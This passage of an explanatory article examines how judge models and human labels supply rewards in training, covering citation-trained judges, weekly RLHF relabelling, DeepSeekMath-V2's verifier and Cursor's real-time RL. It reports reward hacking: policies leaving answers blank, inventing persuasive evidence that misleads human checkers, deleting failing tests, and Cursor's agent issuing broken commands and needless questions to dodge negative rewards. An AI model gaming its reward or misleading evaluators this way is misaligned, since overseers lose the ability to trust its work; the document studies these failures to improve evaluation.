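GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. Scientific Judge's 1.1-point lead is too small to show that it is better overall. It was ahead in physics, where it had the most training data, and behind in computer science.

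The result for 2025 is more impressive because all of those papers appeared after the training period. The base model's pretraining data might still have included some of them, so the researchers also ran the test using only papers that appeared after the base model's release. On these 194 pairs, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%.

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained another copy on computer science alone. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. The judge that had trained on those fields too reached 81.2% and 89.7%, respectively. Some of what makes a paper popular is evidently common to several fields, but most of the gain in physics and mathematics required labels from the field itself, or at least more labels. The gain in biology was nine pairs and could be chance.

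The conference test is easier than it looks because the researchers used only submissions from the top and bottom tenth of the reviewers' scores. The typical pair differed by about six points on a ten-point scale.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It writes eight of these for each paper. A 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, frozen by this stage, then compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. That takes 28 comparisons, and the reward for idea i is the share of its seven contests that it wins:

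r_i = (number of ideas that idea i beats) / 7

An idea that beats five of the others gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Tong and colleagues chose a contest because comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one on its own.

The eight ideas in each group share 28 wins, so their average reward is always 0.5. An idea can earn the full reward by being the best of eight bad ones. The average also stays at 0.5 if the policy learns to exploit the judge, so there is no warning like the reward's jump to nearly 1 in the Cooper experiment.

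### Who judged the ideas

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training and decided each comparison by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later months than those used in training. Tong and colleagues report no human ratings of the ideas.

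Citations explain only part of this success. The researchers also trained a copy of the policy against the 4-billion-parameter judge as it was before it learned from citations. That copy won 73.0% of its comparisons. Since an untrained policy would win about 50% against itself, the judge's citation training accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points gained. On the later starting papers, it accounts for 12.5 of 33.

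In a harder contest, Scientific Thinker's ideas competed with those of the three evaluators, so each evaluator voted on some of its own ideas. Scientific Thinker's average win rate was 54.2%, up from 30.3% before training.

The evaluators also received the prompt the judge had used during training, which asks which of two papers has more citations. Their majority vote was right on 84.4% of the pairs of real papers, so they are competent at that task. But if they favor the same superficial features as the judge, that fault would look like progress in this evaluation.

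### Attention and merit

A paper can be cited because it was right and useful, or because it came from a famous laboratory or introduced a product that everyone has to mention. One test pair compared a framework for extracting structured information from text with Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models. Scientific Judge chose the Gemini report, and its written reasoning mentioned "brand power". The prediction was correct, but it is little evidence of which paper was the better science.

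Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, argue from earlier research that citations and journal decisions reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality. Tong and colleagues accept that citations are imperfect, and they tested whether their judge was only recognising famous authors or popular subjects. They built 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and from the same subfield and quarter of the year, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so the judge does more than recognise fame or popularity. It could still be favouring catchy names or fashionable methods.

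Suppose, for example, that the more-cited paper is the better one in 70% of pairs. A judge that predicted citations perfectly would pick the better paper 70% of the time. One that predicted them with 83% accuracy would do so about 63% of the time, if its mistakes were unrelated to merit (0.83 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.30). More training on citations would bring it closer to 70%, but the labels would not take it any further. Nobody knows how often the more-cited paper is actually better, because there is no agreed measure of merit to compare with citations.

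The remaining errors would follow a pattern, as an answer-checking program's errors do. A policy can't acquire Google's reputation, but it can learn to choose fashionable topics and memorable names. In one published example, Gemini 3 Pro preferred Scientific Thinker's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

### Ideas that nobody has cited

Scientific Thinker's ideas have no citations. All of the judge's labels are for papers that people wrote after doing the research, so the judge gets no corrections on the ideas it rewards. Kimi K2's critic likewise got no corrections on the stories it ranked.

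A real abstract usually reports results that somebody obtained, whereas Scientific Thinker writes abstracts in the same style for studies that never took place. One describes "MarketFlow", a system for financial reasoning, and reports that it makes fewer errors than existing models, although nobody has built it. The untrained policy also writes such abstracts. A strong result in a real paper is a sensible reason to expect citations, but a policy can make one up, so it could win contests by making bolder claims. Tong and colleagues did not test whether theirs had learned to do this.

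*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes another idea generator, which learned the cruder trick of leaving its answer blank. The judge, which had a real abstract for reference, filled in the missing idea itself and gave the generator full marks. The average reward had risen to nearly 1 before the researchers read some samples and noticed.

One way to give a new idea an outcome is to see whether other people later publish something similar. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a language model propose 200 ideas in AI, half of them after searching papers from before June 2023, then looked for close matches among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. It scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its most successful match, and gave zero to ideas with no match.

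The ideas that drew on a search scored 0.297 on average, and the others 0.119. A general-purpose language model rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the first group, the ideas that the model rated higher for novelty or expected impact tended to score slightly lower on the first measure (correlations of −0.29 and −0.23).

This is a reason to be wary of rewarding ideas for how important a language model judges them to be. But an idea that nobody pursued scores zero however good it is, so the method penalises novelty. The training data of the model that proposed the ideas also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the ideas seemed to anticipate. Jiang's judge was not trained on citations, so Scientific Judge might do better. Matching the ideas it rates highest with later papers would be a useful test.

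### Journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations arrive years late and depend on prestige. They instead trained judges to predict where a study was published. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers. A judge read a short description of a study's question and theory, without its methods, results, authors or journal, and predicted the journal's tier.

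Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best judge in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with 59.2% for the best judge.

This doesn't mean that the model judges research better than the editors do. Editors normally decide on a whole paper, and a good question can end up in a minor journal because the study was badly done. The descriptions left out how well the study was done. The judge may also have learned which subjects each journal likes to publish. Gong and colleagues doubt that surface clues explain the result, since the same models scored near chance before training. But a model can learn such clues during training, so they could still explain the result.

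A journal's tier reflects what editors and reviewers in a field were willing to accept. The paper calls it a proxy, not a measure of merit, and warns that it may be biased against novel work. The standard also changes over time. A management judge trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones and put too many studies in the top tier, while a judge trained on newer papers scored 58.3%. A frozen judge can therefore become outdated even if the policy never changes.

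### One scientist's choices

Another approach is to ask what a particular scientist finds worth pursuing. Trehan and Chopra took 19 machine-learning papers and asked eight language models to choose between a next step the authors recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' step in both presentation orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Trehan and Chopra don't assume the authors are right. The recommended step shows only what the authors say should happen next, which may not be what they go on to do.

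*MUSES* (2026) uses the sources that researchers actually cited in their next paper. Rankings based on a researcher's own past work were more than six times as good at finding these sources as rankings based on the work of others in similar areas. A citation shows that a source was useful for a project, but it doesn't show that the project was a good idea.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, come closest to a judge of personal taste. Seven quantum researchers each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the team used these choices to adjust a judge that all seven shared. That judge had learned from a panel of language models that had been given each project's outcome. On new pairs, the adjustment raised accuracy, weighted by the researchers' confidence, only from 0.680 to 0.693. Scientific Judge reached 0.644 after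 the same adjustment.

Fan and colleagues used researchers' later choices mainly as a test. Twenty researchers worked with a system that recorded whether they inspected, refined or adopted a proposal. The study compared a personalised ranking with one from a language model that had read the researcher's history. When the two disagreed and the researcher engaged more with one side's proposal, it was the personalised ranking's choice 68% of the time. Adopting a proposal is a proxy for believing it is worth the effort, and it happens long before anyone knows whether that belief was right.

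None of these outcomes gives the judge labels on what a policy writes during training. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gets closer by collecting opinions on generated ideas. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas from five language models, one of which later became the policy. Each researcher's ratings trained a separate judge. To limit reward hacking, another model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the judge scores it, and the policy loses points for presenting expected results as established.

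The ratings also give a reason to doubt evaluations that rely on language models alone. A judge trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. Judges trained on ratings by three language models were right only 46% to 67% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

When the two researchers each compared their own policy's ideas with GPT-4.1's, one preferred the policy's in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, which could easily be luck. Both judges stayed frozen while the policies trained. Gu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the researchers have no more rating to do, but it also means that neither judge learned what its researcher thought of the policy's new ideas.

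## Fresh human labels: Anthropic's weekly retraining

TIGER's judges were trained on a single batch of ideas rated by two researchers. The alternative is to keep collecting human labels on the policy's current outputs. The AI company Anthropic tried this early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes retraining both the judge and the policy about once a week on new human comparisons.

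### The weekly cycle

Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with a 52-billion-parameter model and asked it for help with any text-only task. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. Each round of retraining had three steps.

1. Anthropic gave the crowdworkers its best current policies, and they compared the answers.
2. It mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new judge on all of them.
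3. It trained a new policy against that judge, starting again from the original model.

The cycle ran for about five weeks and produced 22,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers had already made 96,000 comparisons of earlier models' answers for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues wanted new labels because the judge became less reliable at higher scores. To show this, they split their older comparisons in half and trained a judge on each half. They trained a policy against one judge and checked it with the other. The two judges' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the judge supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other, so the policy was probably exploiting errors that only that judge made. Because both judges were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, this test can't detect the crowdworkers' own mistakes.

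Comparing two answers exposes a fault only if one of them lacks it. When almost every story contains the word "galactic", as in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, choosing between two stories usually gives no information about that word. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely that both answers share a fault, because it makes a policy's answers less varied. Anthropic partly dealt with this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

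### Equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly cycle to one trained only on the older comparisons. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained one judge on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. They trained a second on the same number, about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original model, the weekly policies, and an intermediate system that generated several answers (usually 16) and kept the one an early judge scored highest. Then they trained a policy against each judge with identical settings.

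Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose judge had learned from the mixture. The amount of data was the same, so the difference came from which answers people had labelled. Only a third of the mixture came from the weekly cycle, so the experiment supports labelling the answers of better models but doesn't isolate the benefit of doing so every week. The crowdworkers who compared the policies were also the same kind of people whose choices had trained the judges, so a policy that had learned to exploit their mistakes would have won too.

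Labels became harder to predict as the policies improved. Anthropic's final judge picked the answer people preferred in 74% of test pairs from the original model, 70% from the intermediate system and 67% from the weekly policies.

Meta followed a similar routine a year later. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models, describes more than 1.4 million human comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and five versions of the policy. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was. Meta collected new comparisons before each new version to keep its judge accurate on the latest model's answers. Its helpfulness judge agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. As a policy improves, more of its answers are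 about equally good, so the judge probably learns less from each new label.

Meta also found a drawback to using only the newest data. Through the third version, each policy trained on the best answers from the version just before it, and the third was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

### How quickly a judge ages

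Neither company measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it grades newer models, but Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sorted language models into an older or weaker group, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a newer or stronger group, which solved about 45%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, checked against an answer key. They trained three base models as judges with three methods each, producing nine judges for each group of answers.

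All nine judges trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on the newer answers did better on those than on the older ones, so the newer answers were not simply harder to judge. The judges trained on the newer answers beat those trained on the older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points when both judged newer answers.

Developers can update an existing judge instead of starting from scratch each time. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on the older answers and trained them further on the newer ones. For two of the three base models, the updated judge scored within a point of one trained only on newer answers. For the third, it was 3.3 points behind.

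In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were also less accurate on problems they had not trained on, even when the answers came from the same models. The largest drop was about 10 points, more than any judge lost on newer answers. A developer who collects fresh answers only to old problems will therefore miss this loss of accuracy.

These figures probably understate how quickly a judge becomes outdated in a training run, because the newer models in this study were just better at mathematics and had not trained against the judges.

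### Over-optimisation, round by round

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the judge keeps rising while its real quality falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, tests how far repeated relabelling prevents it. A policy with 410 million parameters was trained against a judge with 70 million. A judge with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and its scores counted as the truth. In each of four rounds, the large judge labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, a new small judge was trained on the labels, and the policy was trained for 6,000 steps.

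In the first round, the policy's true score dropped below zero once its output had moved far enough from the starting model's. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each round kept a positive score even at that distance. Some over-optimisation remained at the end.

The choice of labels and the policy's starting point both made a large difference. Judges trained on the labels from every round did better than judges trained on only the latest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, partly because they had more data. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable option. A policy continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better judge. Anthropic had used the labels from every round and restarted from the original model each time.

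The labeller in this simulation is right by definition, so the experiment shows how much fresh labels help when they are also correct. Real people may mislabel answers, and they may do so more often when a trained policy wrote them.

### When people approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a policy's answers before and after the policy was trained. In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in such work could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the policy wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. In both tasks, participants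 earned more money for correct judgments.

The policies trained on automatic rewards that stood in for human approval. For the questions, one reward came from a judge trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and another from a judge of people's general preferences among chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because that is roughly how the students checked them. After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose.

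| Task and source of the reward | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, judge of chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

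Wen and colleagues never retrained a judge on these human verdicts, but a developer who retrains weekly would collect such verdicts as labels for the next round. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time, so retraining on their verdicts could have made the judge worse.

### A dispute over the set-up

The results may be weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy saw it. GPT-4o estimated that this left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward judges saw none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. Each trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

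Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment with the judge of chatbot preferences. They gave the policy and the judge the full passage, used a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking, but something else in the original set-up must have contributed. In another of their runs, with the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the policy no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate.

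Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that they hid the passage from the judge to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the corrected policy. Wen's figures are therefore good evidence that people given a few minutes accept many persuasive wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to write them. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. They also agree that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

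### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Human labels are noisy even when nobody is trying to persuade the labeller. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. Much of this disagreement presumably comes from haste, or from pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality.

Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose labellers mislabel 20% of answers at random. A judge that fits their labels perfectly will score correct answers 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so it still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The judge can even be more accurate than a typical labeller. In the same sample, Anthropic's largest judge agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from crowdworkers.

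If 65% of people accept a wrong answer, as in the first row of the table, the judge learns to score it at 0.65, higher than any correct answer that fewer people accept. Collecting more labels only brings the judge's score closer to 0.65. Taking a majority vote among several people makes the label wrong more often, if each of them is fooled independently.

| Chance that one labeller is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
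|---|---|---|
| 20%, random mistakes | 10% | 6% |
| 65%, a persuasive wrong answer | 72% | 76% |

Anthropic saw signs of such errors in 2022. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, though they could have found the fault by clicking. The judge had a similar weakness. In one test, it strongly preferred a confident but wrong explanation of how US presidents are elected to "I don't know". The explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, so the pair was unlike those in the training data, but a policy could learn to write such explanations if they earned a high reward.

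Weekly relabelling therefore can't correct the mistakes that a judge shares with its labellers.

### Better labels

The most direct remedy is to give evaluators more time. The correct answers to Wen's questions also came from people, who worked in groups of three to five with no time limit. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words), which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Much of their error may therefore come from the deadline, and a developer could remove that error by paying for perhaps five times as much of their time.

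More expertise should help too. The Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that experts can label work as demanding as mathematical proofs. But the students in Wen's study already knew Python and still accepted almost half of the faulty programs. Wen and colleagues did not test how more skilled evaluators would change the results.

AI models can also help labellers check answers by writing critiques, generating test cases, breaking a task into smaller parts or debating the answer in front of them. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which is where labellers need them. Generated test cases look promising for programs, since the students wrote only a few simple ones. Letting a model do all the labelling is riskier, because the judge then inherits that model's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey.

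Another option is to ask people for reasons as well as verdicts. A judge trained on verdicts alone can earn its reward by guessing, and written critiques make that harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques that people had written. A second model learned from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of each pair should cover. It then compared the judge's own critique with the list and scored it as

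q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique got right, u the number it left out and e the number it got wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earned nothing for a wrong verdict. For a right one it earned 1 plus a bonus proportional to q.

Judges trained on human critiques as well as verdicts outperformed those trained on verdicts alone across seven benchmarks. They can learn from the critiques what to look for, such as whether a quotation supports the claim, and apply it to pairs that have no critique. But written critiques are scarce and expensive to collect. They also don't correct labellers' mistakes, because a labeller who believes an invented statistic will praise it in the critique.

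### Ten hours of reading

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls repeated relabelling effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". In Baldo and colleagues' set-up, a policy wrote 512 answers at each of 200 steps, 102,400 in total. At three minutes each, labelling them all would take 5,120 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. Anthropic collected about 4,400 comparisons a week. People can therefore label only a sample of what a policy writes, and the judge has to generalise to the rest.

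Choosing the sample well can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the judge and the policy as labels arrived, and used the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty to help choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, the Google DeepMind team expects a much larger reduction at a million labels. The method also changed how the policy learns, so fresher labels account for only part of the gain.

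Reducing the number of labels needed helps less when each label takes a whole day. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* (2026), about a software-writing agent, reports that one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A 200,000-token attempt is about 150,000 words, which would take about ten hours just to read. If the policy makes 16 attempts at each task, labelling one task would take a month of full-time work.

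People can instead look at only the finished program, but they will then miss cases where an agent reached a good result by unacceptable means, such as deleting a test it could not pass. A summary is quicker to read, but if the policy writes it, the summary too can be persuasive and wrong.

### Users as labellers

Repeated human labelling was still widespread in industry in 2025, according to Wolf and colleagues. But developers now combine it with faster signals. Moonshot, for example, added automatic checks when it trained Kimi K2's critic. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gets its fresh labels from the editor's users.

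Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* (2026) describes a cycle that produces a new version of the coding agent every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the agent's weights. *Tab RL* describes a similar system for the model that suggests code while a programmer types. The delay there is 1.5 to 2 hours, including the time to release a version and gather data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

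Cursor uses these reactions to reward the policy, but they could equally serve as labels for a judge. They cover exactly what the current policy writes, arrive within hours, and don't require paid labelers. They are less reliable evidence that code is correct, because a user may accept code that merely looks right. Code that remains in place later is a better sign, since people tend to remove code that breaks, though a hidden security flaw could stay for years.

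Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen's experiment reflects ordinary training on paid annotators' labels, but they note that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading models in real products. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's account, Cursor's agent learned cruder tricks, such as issuing broken commands to avoid negative rewards and asking the user unnecessary questions to put off editing code.

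## Expert labels that the verifier takes over: DeepSeekMath-V2

Labelling mathematical proofs by hand is slow. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the mathematician Lauren Williams calls grading AI-written solutions a "painful, thankless task". In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek describe a way to give most of this task to the judge, which they call the verifier. They first trained it on scores from mathematicians, then used its repeated checks to label new proofs. In the last two rounds of training, these checks replaced human labelling entirely.

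### Three possible scores

The team collected 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s and the output has the required format, the verifier's reward is

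1 − |s′ − s|

This reward favours cautious scores. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the experts scored a proof 1, and a 30% chance each for 0.5 and 0. The verifier earns 0.55 on average by answering 1 and 0.65 by answering 0.5, although 1 is the most likely score.

### Invented faults

A more serious weakness is that the reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. If experts gave a proof 0 because step 7 divides by a number that could be zero, a verifier that also gives it 0 but wrongly finds fault with step 3 still gets the full reward. The update then makes such false criticisms more likely.

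This happens often enough to distort test results. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 888 university- and doctoral-level proofs that experts had annotated in detail. When a rejection counted only if its reasons also matched the experts' analysis, the share of invalid proofs that the models caught fell by 12.3 points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

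Rewarding only the verdict can also ruin the verifier's writing. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the verifier repeat phrases, get stuck in loops and conclude abruptly, yet still earn a reward whenever its final verdict was right. Once this began, the model often degenerated within five to ten training steps. The researchers had another language model look for such passages and cancel the reward.

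DeepSeek's remedy was a second judge, the meta-verifier. Experts scored the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. The verifier's reward then became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × q

where q is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. If the meta-verifier recognises the complaint about step 3 as invented and gives it q = 0, the verifier earns nothing. DeepSeek then trained one model to do both jobs.

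The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and the reward, so the ratings would also have risen if the verifier had only learned what the meta-verifier rewards. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after this training would be better evidence.

Kong and colleagues made a more independent comparison, between a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts and one rewarded for its reasons too. The first caught 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second caught 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain is only a few proofs. Their meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with one that an expert had written.

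The same idea works outside mathematics. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons match people's reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no human reasons and instead trains the judge to prefer the better-justified judgments among those that reach the same correct verdict. This training raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders of presentation by up to 14.8 percentage points.

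### A policy that grades its own proofs

DeepSeek's policy also has to assess its work. When the researchers first asked it to write a proof and grade it in one answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s″ − s|) × q

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s″ is the policy's own score, and q is the meta-verification rating of the policy's self-analysis. A policy that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it rates the proof as perfect and 0.24 if it identifies the faults accurately. A perfect proof that the policy also rates as perfect gets 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix faults before answering.

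All of these quantities except s″ come from the verifier, though. If the verifier misses a flaw, the policy earns the full reward for a wrong proof and for expressing confidence in it.

### From expert labels to automatic ones

Each round of training began with the verifier. The policy then started from the verifier's weights and trained against its scores. As the policy improved, its errors became harder to spot, and experts needed more time to label its proofs. DeepSeek first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses. The researchers then noticed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and automated the whole procedure:

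1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m checks of whether the fault is real. The analysis stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them stand, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported fault stands, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

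Here is how the rule treats four made-up cases with n = 16 and k = 2.

| Results of the 16 analyses | Label |
|---|---|
| Three give 0 and stand; the others give 1 | 0 |
| Two give 0 and fail the checks; the others give 1 | 1 |
| One gives 0 and stands; the others give 1 | None |
| Five give 0.5 and stand; one gives 0 and fails the checks; the others give 1 | None |

The last case is odd because one invented fatal error blocks the label even though five confirmed analyses agree on 0.5. This happens because the rule as written considers only the lowest score.

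The automatic procedure fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, so DeepSeek presumably discarded disputed proofs. This saves money, but the verifier could probably learn most from them.

### Sixteen analyses of one flaw

Suppose that a single analysis finds a particular flaw with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of sixteen independent analyses finds it is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97

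If k = 2 and the checks are always right, the proof gets a low label 86% of the time. In another 11% of cases, only one analysis finds the flaw and the proof drops out. In the remaining 3%, the proof wrongly gets a label of 1.

Most of these labels therefore correct the verifier, which would have accepted the proof four times out of five on a single reading. In the earlier example of a hundred answers, the judge's own verdicts corrected nothing, but here the label draws on sixteen readings, so training on it can teach the verifier to find the flaw in a single reading.

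False alarms add up in the same way. If each analysis of a correct proof has a 5% chance of reporting a fault that isn't there, sixteen analyses will produce at least one false alarm for 56% of correct proofs. The checks in step 2 are meant to remove these false alarms.

But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, its probability of finding one is 0, whether it runs one analysis, sixteen or a thousand. The wrong proof gets a 1, and training on that label reinforces the mistake.

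An average detection rate can hide that the verifier always misses some flaws. Suppose it has a 40% chance of finding each of half the flaws and never finds the other half. A single analysis still finds 20% of flaws on average, as before, but sixteen analyses together find only 50% instead of 97%.

Real verifiers seem to miss some kinds of flaw more than others. Kong and colleagues sorted the errors in invalid proofs that two models had accepted. Faulty reasoning and structural problems, such as incomplete arguments, made up 88% of the misses for GPT-5.5 and 84% for a much weaker model. Checking one model with another may therefore help less than one would hope.

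Changing how a checker works may help more than running it repeatedly. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) ran several checkers three times on 21 proofs. The standard checkers missed flawed statements embedded in the proofs. An agent that checked each step strictly found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs, but it also rejected three of the eleven valid ones.

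Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that taking a majority vote over repeated checks barely improved a verifier, because most checks miss a subtle error. Rejecting a proof if any check reported an error worked much better. They also examined cases where a model had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as fully correct. Of 20 objections from GPT-5, 18 concerned real faults, nine of them critical, but 18 of the 20 from the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. DeepSeek's second check is therefore most useful when the verifier is weak, while a strong verifier can find errors that the human labels missed.

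### Results from experts and from the verifier

DeepSeek tested the finished model on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest in North America, as well as on several other problem sets. Experts graded some of the results, and the model's own verifier graded the rest.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
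| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit for another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | Scores rise as the model revises its proofs | Its own verifier |

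(The percentages for IMO-ProofBench are from a chart described in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.)

The competition results are strong. The IMO and CMO scores were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

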